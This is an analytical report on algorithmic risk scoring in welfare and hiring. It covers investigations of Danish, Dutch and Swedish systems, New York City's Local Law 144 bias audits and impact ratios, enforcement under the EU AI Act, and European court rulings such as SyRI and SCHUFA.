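Agencies usually object that disclosure would help fraudsters. This is plausible for some variables, because a claimant who knew that a change of address raised their score might not report one. But the risk of fraud is a poor reason to hide results broken down by sex or country of birth, which claimants can't change to avoid a check. Lighthouse put this point to the Swedish agency, which declined to explain how such results could help anyone evade its controls.

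### Document requests as an audit method

In December 2025 Amnesty published its *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit*, a guide for campaigners, journalists and affected communities who want to investigate public-sector algorithms. It draws on Amnesty's own cases, including the Danish one. GIJN's *How We Did It*, an account by Amnesty's researchers for a network of investigative journalists, shows the method at work in Denmark:

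1. The researchers began at their desks. They read the laws behind the system, earlier investigations and company records, to find out who ran the software and who had built it.
2. They interviewed officials, politicians, academics and journalists, and held interviews and group discussions with people who receive benefits.
3. They requested documents, code and data from every body that might hold some, and pieced together the system from what they received.

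Amnesty calls this approach "socio-technical", meaning that investigators examine the software together with the institution that uses it. If an agency refuses to hand over code, they can still establish which data it collects, whether it tests for bias, and what happens to people after they are flagged. The nursing-home case came from a group discussion and would not appear in a table of error rates.

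The interviews are weaker evidence of how common a problem is. Amnesty found many of its interviewees through organisations that represent disadvantaged groups, and people were reluctant to talk because they feared the authorities. The interviewees' accounts show what an investigation can do to someone, but they can't establish that one group faces more investigations than another.

Experience in several countries suggests requesting evaluations as well as code, and approaching more than one body. The Swedish reporters got their data from a supervisory body. In Britain, the Public Law Project obtained an internal assessment of a model used to check payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Computer Weekly reports that the February 2024 assessment found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in who the model referred for checks.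 Because the government had already measured these disparities, the campaigners needed only the assessment.

A request places a legal duty on an authority to respond, which an outside test cannot do. The duty is fairly narrow, because an authority that has never measured its errors by group can truthfully answer that it has no such document, as UDK did. The duty also mostly does not extend to private firms. NNIT, which helped develop UDK's models, cited confidentiality when Amnesty asked about its contract.

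### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

In June 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam spent years developing to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation. The city tried to avoid the mistakes of other cities, including those behind the childcare-benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. It left sex, nationality and age out of the model, along with obvious proxies such as postal codes. It also consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

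Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers gave some cases in the training data more weight and others less, which reduced the gap. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on live applications. The disparities returned, but the model now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city ended the project.

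The correction had balanced errors among people in old files, and the new applicants probably differed from them. A model corrected until it looks fair on one set of data may not look fair on another.

This raises a problem for rules that rely on good process. Amsterdam examined its data, tested for bias, documented its choices and consulted the people affected, which is most of what the AI Act will require and NIST recommends. If the city had stopped after its tests on old files, its records would have looked impressive even though the model treated people unequally in practice.

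The same facts also support a more favorable view of Amsterdam's process. The city discovered the problem because it ran a pilot, measured the results by group and compared the model with its caseworkers, the kind of comparison NIST recommends. Without the pilot, Amsterdam might have used the model for years, as Rotterdam did with its own.

The city's willingness to stop mattered most, because neither the Act nor the framework would have forced it to. A city with a tighter budget, or more political capital invested in the project, could have examined the same results, recorded the remaining risk as acceptable and carried on. Good process is therefore most useful if it includes a test in live use and a limit that the organisation sets beforehand and publishes.

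### What defenders of these tools answer

Agencies that use risk scores argue that they cannot investigate everyone, so they have to choose somehow. The Swedish agency says its models find more mistakes than random selection. It calls risk-based checks standard practice, which banks, insurers and shops also use. Rotterdam adds that quick checks can help claimants, because an overpayment that goes unnoticed for years leaves them with a larger debt.

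Human selection may be no fairer than selection by a model. Rotterdam's caseworkers recorded comments on people's appearance, and the city's themed investigations could deliberately single out young men in one neighbourhood. When a city abandons a model, the old biases may continue without anyone measuring them. A model at least applies the same formula to everyone, and outsiders can test it if they get access.

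This argument supports comparing models with caseworkers, as Amsterdam did, but it does little to justify using models that nobody has compared with any alternative. It also depends on openness, because an agency can hardly claim that software is easier to scrutinise than people while refusing to release the software, its variables and its results.

Agencies also rely heavily on the argument that a human makes the final decision. This protects some people from losing money, but a caseworker can clear someone only after an investigation, and that may involve strangers searching an innocent person's home. The human check comes too late to prevent this harm, and people in groups that suffer it more often are still being treated differently.

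Random selection would treat everyone equally, but it would find fewer mistakes per check, so an agency would have to investigate more innocent people to recover the same amount. A sensible compromise would be to choose most cases by checking specific facts, such as overlapping payments, and to keep a random sample large enough to measure errors by group.

### Which systems are still running

The public record for late 2026 is patchy, and most of the agencies have not published a current list of their models.

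| System | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Rotterdam | On hold since 2021. The city was designing a replacement in 2023; it is unclear whether one is in use. |
| Sweden, benefit for parents of sick children | Out of use since the summer of 2025, with no plans to resume at that time. |
| Sweden, other risk profiles | In use in March 2026, with a new one in a pilot. |
| Denmark | In use when Amnesty reported in November 2024. It is unclear which models still run. |
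| France | In use when the organisations went to court in October 2024. The current position is unclear. |
| Amsterdam | Ended after the 2023 pilot. |

The AI Act's database should eventually make it easier to find out whether a welfare agency still scores its claimants, though agencies may not have to register older models until 2030. Until then, outsiders will usually have to send the agency another request for information.

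## Whether organisations comply when they must report on themselves

The AI Act and NIST's framework both rely on organisations to examine their own systems honestly. There is little direct evidence of whether organisations do, because the Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet and no regulator supervises the use of NIST's framework. The closest evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required employers to commission bias tests of their hiring software and publish the results.

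### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or recommends people for hiring or promotion and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the software, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the software will assess.

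The auditor must not have helped to build or use the software, and must have no job with the employer or vendor and no significant financial interest in either. But the employer hires and pays the auditor, so the audit is a commissioned one.

A first violation of Local Law 144 costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Bad results do not violate Local Law 144, so an employer can publish a large gap between groups and keep using the software, although it may then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

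### How an auditor calculates the impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. If the software selects candidates, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the software moves forward, and compares it with the highest rate:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In the worked example in the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 52%, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 44%. White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. That is slightly above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The law does not mention this rule, but anyone reading an audit is likely to have it in mind.

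The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for each combination of sex and ethnic group. Only one combination in the city's example falls below 0.8. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which is reasonable when figures are this unstable, but an auditor could then leave out the only poor result in the city's example.

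Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. The auditor of such a tool compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss large disparities among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, all 20 could be men.

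### How employers decide whether the law covers them

Under the city's rules, software substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose two firms use the same software to score résumés, and both also give applicants an interview and a written test. The law covers the first firm, which gives the software's score 40% of the weight and the other two 30% each, but not the second, which weights all three equally. The second firm therefore does not have to audit the software or notify its applicants. A firm is not exempt just because a person makes the final choice. In the city's own example, a tool that only screens résumés at an early stage still needs an audit.

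For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues studied the public comments on the city's draft rules and interviewed auditors. They found that industry lobbying shaped both the definition and the decision to leave out traits such as age and disability, according to *Auditing the Audits* (2025) by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues.

An employer that concludes the law does not cover it does not have to tell anyone. The AI Act is stricter on this point, because a provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption must write down its reasoning and register the system.

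### Searching for the reports

In the autumn of 2023, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job seeker might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct mistakes.

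The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published a report and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The sample also included employers found in the researchers' earlier search for audits, which may have inflated the share of employers with a report. On the other hand, the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

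Some reports were probably online but too hard to find. Students looking for a report often gave up after clicking through an average of 19 pages. Professionals struggled too. Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black (*NYC AI Audit Law*) had found five companies' results using tips from lawyers and auditors, whereas Wright and colleagues had already collected reports from 14 employers by early August.

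Even applicants who found a report could do little with it. None of the reports explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it.

### What a missing report means

Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a search might find nothing, and the employer's legal position is different in each. The searches therefore don't show that 95% of these employers were breaking the law.

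| Possible reason | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such software | No |
| It uses the software but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the software |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its software | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the software |
| It has an audit but is withholding the results | Yes |
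| It sends its notices by email or post | Not for that reason, though it must still publish the audit |
| It has published the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the audit summary must be clear and conspicuous |

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An outsider can count the employers that have published something, but cannot calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many were required to publish. The evidence is therefore insufficient to support news reports that everyone ignores the law.

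Consumer Reports, a consumer group, emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but nobody could check how they used their software.

European researchers are likely to face the same problem, because private employers will not have to register their use of high-risk software in the AI Act's database.

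### Why an employer might withhold an audit

The audits that employers did publish looked very good. The 18 reports in the Cornell study included duplicates, and only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 distinct reports were below 0.8. But according to Wright and colleagues, the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit of software that the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

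Withholding a bad result can make financial sense. A ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, and a lawsuit may cost far more than the city's fines, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. They describe one employer that had taken down a report with two areas below 0.8 before their study began. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the software.

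The auditors reported impressions rather than measurements, and people who sell audits have some interest in the problem seeming widespread. Later evidence also shows that employers publish some poor figures. Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

That figure is not directly comparable with nine in 386, because the two count different things. One audit may contain 20 ratios, and a single low one is enough to put it among the 53%. When Gerchick and colleagues treated the results for sex, for race and for combinations of the two as separate sets, 23% of the sets contained a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

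Selective publication probably makes the software look better in the public record than it is, though nobody can tell by how much. The AI Act avoids this incentive to leave out bad results by keeping technical documentation confidential. A vendor has less reason to fear recording one if only an authority can read it, but outsiders then see no figures at all.

### What the published audits leave out

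An employer can follow the rules and still publish an audit that reveals almost nothing about its own hiring, because the rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same software. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer named in the report.

If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data instead, as happened in 16% of the reports. In some audits, the applicants' scores were random numbers. Random scores will usually look fair to every group, however the software would treat real people.

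Missing information about applicants is a more common weakness. Of the audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for more than half. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all of these applicants belonged to one group and that the software had selected either none or all of them.

The city's worked example leaves out 250 people whose sex or ethnic group is unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected every one, the impact ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

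On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could do the calculation might really be below 0.8. They accept that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28%. That is still a lot of uncertainty for ratios that employers publish to two or three decimal places.

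Reporting is worst for small groups. In the Cornell study, employers left out 20% of the ratios because a group was too small, and most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous people. The 2% rule and the general shortage of data make discrimination against these applicants very hard to detect.

Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening, though the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave "passed" verdicts even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had given a failing verdict.

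Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work at a company that audits algorithms, also criticise the required tests. After building a tool to automate the audits, they raised concerns in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* about the metrics, the reliability of the data and the groups that the law leaves out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) attributes part of the problem to the rules, which leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

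### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, mostly waited for complaints. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the previous administration had given it no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that it had not received a significant number of complaints.

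A low number of complaints would be reassuring if applicants knew when software had rejected them and could easily report it. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, tested how easily people could report it. Auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

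The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, covers enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. During that time the department reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving auditors' independence, methods and public posting. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

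The choice of companies was a bigger flaw than the missed violations. All 32 came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers that had published audits, so the department could learn nothing from this about employers that had not published any.

Accounts differ on whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. The law's text at least partly supports the Comptroller, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court over violations without requiring a complaint.

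Timko and Schmidt, whose employer sells bias audits, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department promised to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified. Although it had done little to look for non-compliance, the department said that it saw no evidence that the problem was widespread.

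Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department's larger budget, additional staff, new research division and new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has shown an early interest in algorithmic decisions. It is unclear whether the department has penalised anyone under Local Law 144. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action.

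The city also relies on its own agencies to report the software they use. After a separate state audit raised this in August 2026, City & State (2026) quoted a technology office spokesperson as saying that the city's latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. The record could mean that agencies have become more candid or that they have bought more software.

### What European organisations know how to assess

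The best European evidence so far concerns whether organisations would know how to comply. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises EU institutions and member states, studied how developers and users of high-risk systems assess the risks to people's rights. Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* reports that the study drew on 38 interviews with suppliers, users and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The interviewees worked in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

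FRA (2025) announced in December that many people in the field did not know how to assess or mitigate these risks systematically. This differs from the problem in New York, where some employers apparently did not disclose unfavourable results. An organisation that doesn't know what to look for could fill in its fundamental rights impact assessment in good faith and still miss discrimination. Worked examples and training might help such an organisation, but fines would not help much.

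FRA also warns in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the Act's broad definitions of AI and high-risk systems could introduce loopholes. This is plausible, since New York City's definition let employers with identical software reach opposite conclusions about whether they had to comply.

The study's 38 interviews are spread over five countries and five fields, which leaves one or two for each combination, too few to estimate how common any practice is. The timing also limits the findings. In the presentation *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, agency researcher van der Have (2025) explains that the interviews took place in 2024, around the Act's adoption, when people were unsure what it would require. Some of them have probably learned a good deal since. The interviews also rely on what people say about their assessments, which may differ from what is in their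 files.

### What it means to adopt a framework

Surveys can reach many more organisations than interviews, but a headline figure for "adoption" may mean very little, because a company can truthfully report using NIST's framework after following only a small part of it. A company that reports preparing for the AI Act may have rebuilt its testing process or just held one meeting. The survey's funding also matters, because a firm that sells compliance services benefits if companies look unprepared.

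Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and cite an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. The gap between these figures may overstate non-compliance with New York's Local Law 144, because some tracking software may do little more than store applications, and the law expressly excludes a plain database. A better survey would ask about things an outsider could verify, such as whether the company compared selection rates between groups in the past year and who saw the results.

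Even a reliable count of adopters would not show whether the NIST framework reduces discrimination. It is unclear whether anyone has tested its effect on measured disparities. A convincing test would compare each group's results before and after an organisation adopted the framework, and would also need results from similar organisations that did not adopt it. The framework does not require anyone to publish these results.

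New York's annual audits should have allowed comparison over time, but Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a successor from 2024. Some employers had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. Some used data from the same period in both years. Without version numbers, it was hard to tell whether a ratio had improved because of better software, different applicants or a different choice of data.

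### Whether reporting changes decisions

Wright and colleagues are critical of Local Law 144 but think it may still do some good inside companies. To get an audit, an employer has to find out what its software does, measure the outcomes and discuss whether it needs the software. One company told the researchers it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law.

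The duty to report therefore changed some decisions even though there were no known fines. It is harder to say whether it reduced discrimination. An employer that drops its software goes back to human recruiters, who may be more or less biased than the software, and no law requires it to publish an impact ratio for their decisions.

Developers can also change course in response to their own records. Amsterdam corrected its welfare model, and later dropped it, because of results it had measured itself. Rotterdam had a script for checking which groups scored highest but never used it. The Amsterdam case is decent evidence that measuring a system can change what its developers do. It is weaker evidence that paperwork alone can do so, since a description of the model would not have revealed those results.

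Connecticut's new law borrows from New York's but drops the compulsory audit, as Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell applicants and workers about the software, and courts may take anti-bias testing into account when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test that New York's law does not, but they will still have no duty to publish any serious gap they find.

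## How European courts and regulators have enforced the rules

New York's enforcement relied on complaints, and few people made them. The EU AI Act gives regulators much stronger powers, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. So far, European courts and regulators have used older laws against automated systems, mostly laws on privacy and data protection.

### What a market surveillance authority can do

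If the invented city's vendor broke the Act, the national market surveillance authority would be the main body able to take action. Under Article 74, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the authority is entitled to full access to the technical documentation and the data used to train, validate and test the software. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to check compliance and has found other tests insufficient.

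These authorities also have the general powers of EU product-safety inspectors, who can visit premises unannounced, obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. An authority could therefore run invented claims through the vendor's software, whereas the claimants' association would commit fraud by filing such claims with the city.

Under Article 79, an authority that suspects a risk to fundamental rights proceeds as follows:

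1. It evaluates whether the system complies with the Act, and informs the public bodies that protect the rights concerned.
2. If the system does not comply, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company fails to act, it restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the system too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides.

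Fifteen working days is hardly enough time to collect better data and retrain a model, so a vendor with a serious bias problem might have to take its software off the market while it looks for a solution.

Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but still endanger fundamental rights. After consulting the relevant rights body, the authority must require the company to remove the risk. This matters for discrimination because a biased product can meet every listed requirement. The authority would still have to decide how large a disparity is too large.

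An authority can also challenge a provider's claim that its system is exempt from the high-risk rules, and the provider faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid them.

Member states decide who enforces the rules for benefits and hiring software. They must choose a data-protection authority or a similarly independent body for policing, migration and justice, while financial supervisors normally cover banks. Several countries have chosen their telecoms regulator as the main authority. Such an agency has experience inspecting companies but may never have handled a discrimination case.

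### Equality bodies, complaints and collective actions

Equality bodies and data-protection authorities are more familiar with the subject. Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain any documentation the Act requires, if they need it for their work. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether someone broke equality law, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. For the benefits score, an equality body could request a test comparing false positive rates in groups A and B, something no claimant could demand.

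Since July 2026, these bodies have had to send requests for documents to the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the vendor or the city if necessary. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that the bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. The change spares equality bodies from finding the right company but makes them depend on another agency, so they have nowhere to send these requests in a country without a market surveillance authority.

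Anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the AI Act. In *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the European Commission expects complaints to be essential to enforcement. But the authority only has to take them into account and handle them under its own procedures, and the Act does not guarantee an investigation. Claimants who don't know that software flagged them are also unlikely to complain.

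Article 110 lets approved consumer organisations sue over breaches of the Act on behalf of many people, asking a court to stop a practice or order redress. This should help a bank's customers, but benefit claimants probably cannot use it against the city, because the procedure is for consumers dealing with businesses.

### How large the fines are

Article 99 sets three maximum fines, each the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover:

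| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million or 7% |
| Breaking most of a provider's or deployer's duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving an authority false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €30 million for training hiring software on badly biased data. A small vendor with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000, even if half the cities in its country used its benefits-scoring software. When setting the fine, the authority must also consider how many people the breach affected and how badly.

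The city may not be fined at all, because each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. The Act also sets no maximum fine for breaching Article 27, so a bank or city that skipped its fundamental rights impact assessment would face only whatever penalty national law provides. The Act does not give the people harmed a share of any fine or a right to compensation.

### What the AI Office took over

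The 2026 amendments gave the European Commission's AI Office exclusive power to supervise the providers of two kinds of AI system. One is a system built on a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots, if the same company or group developed both the model and the system. The other is a system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The exceptions include the systems of banks and police forces.

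If OpenAI sold a hiring product based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while national authorities would supervise the employers who used the product. If a start-up built the same product on OpenAI's model, a national authority would supervise the start-up. The AI Office would supervise Facebook's delivery of job ads if the Act covers it, and the national authority would still supervise the city's benefits score.

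The AI Office can inspect premises, make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers closely resemble those of European competition regulators, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The office can fine providers for breaking any provision that applies to them, and must publish its decisions and name the companies. A national authority that suspects one of these providers can ask the office to investigate, but may wait up to four months for an answer.

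### Which powers apply now, and who can use them

Most of these enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, and the rules on national penalties since August 2025. Authorities can already act against banned practices, such as social scoring, and against companies that fail to tell people they are talking to a chatbot. They cannot yet punish a vendor for poor training data or a missing bias test.

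Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation, applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems. The article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply yet, so a claimant who relied on Article 86 today would probably fail.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most missed the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found the following position on 17 June 2026:

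| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Had named both a market surveillance authority and the authority that approves outside assessors | 9 |
| Had named one of them, proposed a law or announced a choice | 12 |
| Had named neither | 6 |

The Netherlands, Sweden and France, where journalists and campaigners had exposed problems with welfare scoring, were in the middle group. By contrast, all 27 states had named the bodies that can request documents under Article 77. Many of those bodies therefore had a right to documents before their country had a market surveillance authority to supply them.

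Even a country that has passed a law may not be ready. The Future of Life Institute counted Denmark among the nine because a 2025 law had named its authorities. But according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), the Danish ministry responsible said in August 2026 that it was still working on naming them. A bill on supervision had lapsed because of the March election. The 2025 law may cover only some of the Act's rules, which would explain the discrepancy. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council objected that people who came across an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

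The official list of contact points was even shorter, with eight entries in March 2026 according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). An undated version of the Commission's list also has eight, three of which still await final adoption at the national level.

It is unclear how many national authorities have enough money and staff. The Act requires states to provide adequate resources, but the Commission's first report on whether they have done so is not due until August 2028. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times finding that staffing and budget constraints have hampered enforcement at EU level and that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. That unit deals with advanced general-purpose models, so its size is little indication of how many people will check benefits or hiring software.

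### The SyRI judgment

The best-known European court ruling on welfare software came in February 2020, more than four years before the EU adopted the AI Act. It concerned System Risk Indication (SyRI), a Dutch government system that combined up to 17 categories of data, including tax, housing, debt and benefits records. The government used SyRI to identify people who might be committing fraud and produce risk reports on them for the authorities.

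Privacy and human-rights organisations and the trade union federation FNV sued the state. They had neither the risk model nor figures on whom it had flagged, and relied mainly on the legislation, government documents and what the state had disclosed. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, wrote to the court, warning that the system singled out poor neighbourhoods.

The state refused to disclose the model or its risk indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. The refusal damaged its case because, without the model, the court could not check the state's claim that SyRI merely compared data and was less sophisticated than the claimants alleged.

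The District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the legislation too opaque and its safeguards too weak to justify the intrusion. The state did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

The court saw a risk that SyRI would link people to fraud because of low income or a migration background, particularly since the state had used it only in "problem" neighbourhoods. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated, but without the indicators it could not tell whether the state had dealt with the risk.

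The state lost the privacy case over SyRI because it kept the system's workings secret, and that secrecy also prevented the court from deciding whether SyRI discriminated. Lawyers elsewhere can reuse the transparency argument, but a government can answer it by passing a clearer law with better safeguards and running a similar system under it.

### The childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal did far more damage than SyRI is known to have done. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay too much. A family could lose its entire benefit for the year over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

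The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications by the risk of errors or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials also used nationality when they searched for organised fraud. The software was only one cause of the harm, because the strict repayment rules and the hostility of some officials would have hurt many families without any model.

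Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which relied mainly on official reports, argued that the model's use of nationality as a sign of risk was racial profiling, and that a self-learning model could reinforce its own risk assessments. Officials who checked a flagged application received no explanation of its high score, so they could not easily correct the model.

The Dutch data-protection authority, which had the power to demand internal records, published its findings on the country's tax authority in July 2020. The tax authority had kept data on the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, though it didn't need this data to decide on their benefits. The regulator found that the tax authority's use of nationality to assess risk was discriminatory, and therefore unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law.

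The choice of law mattered because the EU's Racial Equality Directive expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality from its scope. A claimant relying on it must show that nationality served as a proxy for ethnic origin, which the data-protection regulator did not need to do.

In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax authority €2.75 million. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, listing about 270,000 people. The publicity probably hurt the tax authority more than the fines did, since one part of the state was paying another.

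A parliamentary inquiry led to heavier consequences. It concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, but was still processing claims years later.

Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court upheld the strict repayment rules in case after case, and it later acknowledged its part in the scandal. A judge reading a single parent's file could see that a receipt was missing, but not that officials had singled out parents by nationality. The discrimination came to light because parents and their lawyers persisted, and journalists and members of parliament kept demanding documents.

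### Credit scores and the right to an explanation

Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice have extended what individuals can demand. Both concern credit scores but also apply to other automated decisions under the GDPR.

In the first case, a German bank refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the weights of the factors secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. This argument would have put SCHUFA outside the GDPR's restriction on decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects.

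In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Without this interpretation, the customer could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and the credit agency would not have had to tell her.

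*SCHUFA* weakens the common defence that a human makes the final decision. In the invented city, officials investigate everyone the software flags. If payments also stop automatically, a claimant could argue that the flag is the real decision. That argument would be harder to make if the flag only led to a letter asking for documents, because a court might not consider that consequence serious enough.

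In the second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, how it had reached the result. The Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a mathematical formula alone is not.

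If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. National law cannot automatically exempt trade secrets from disclosure.

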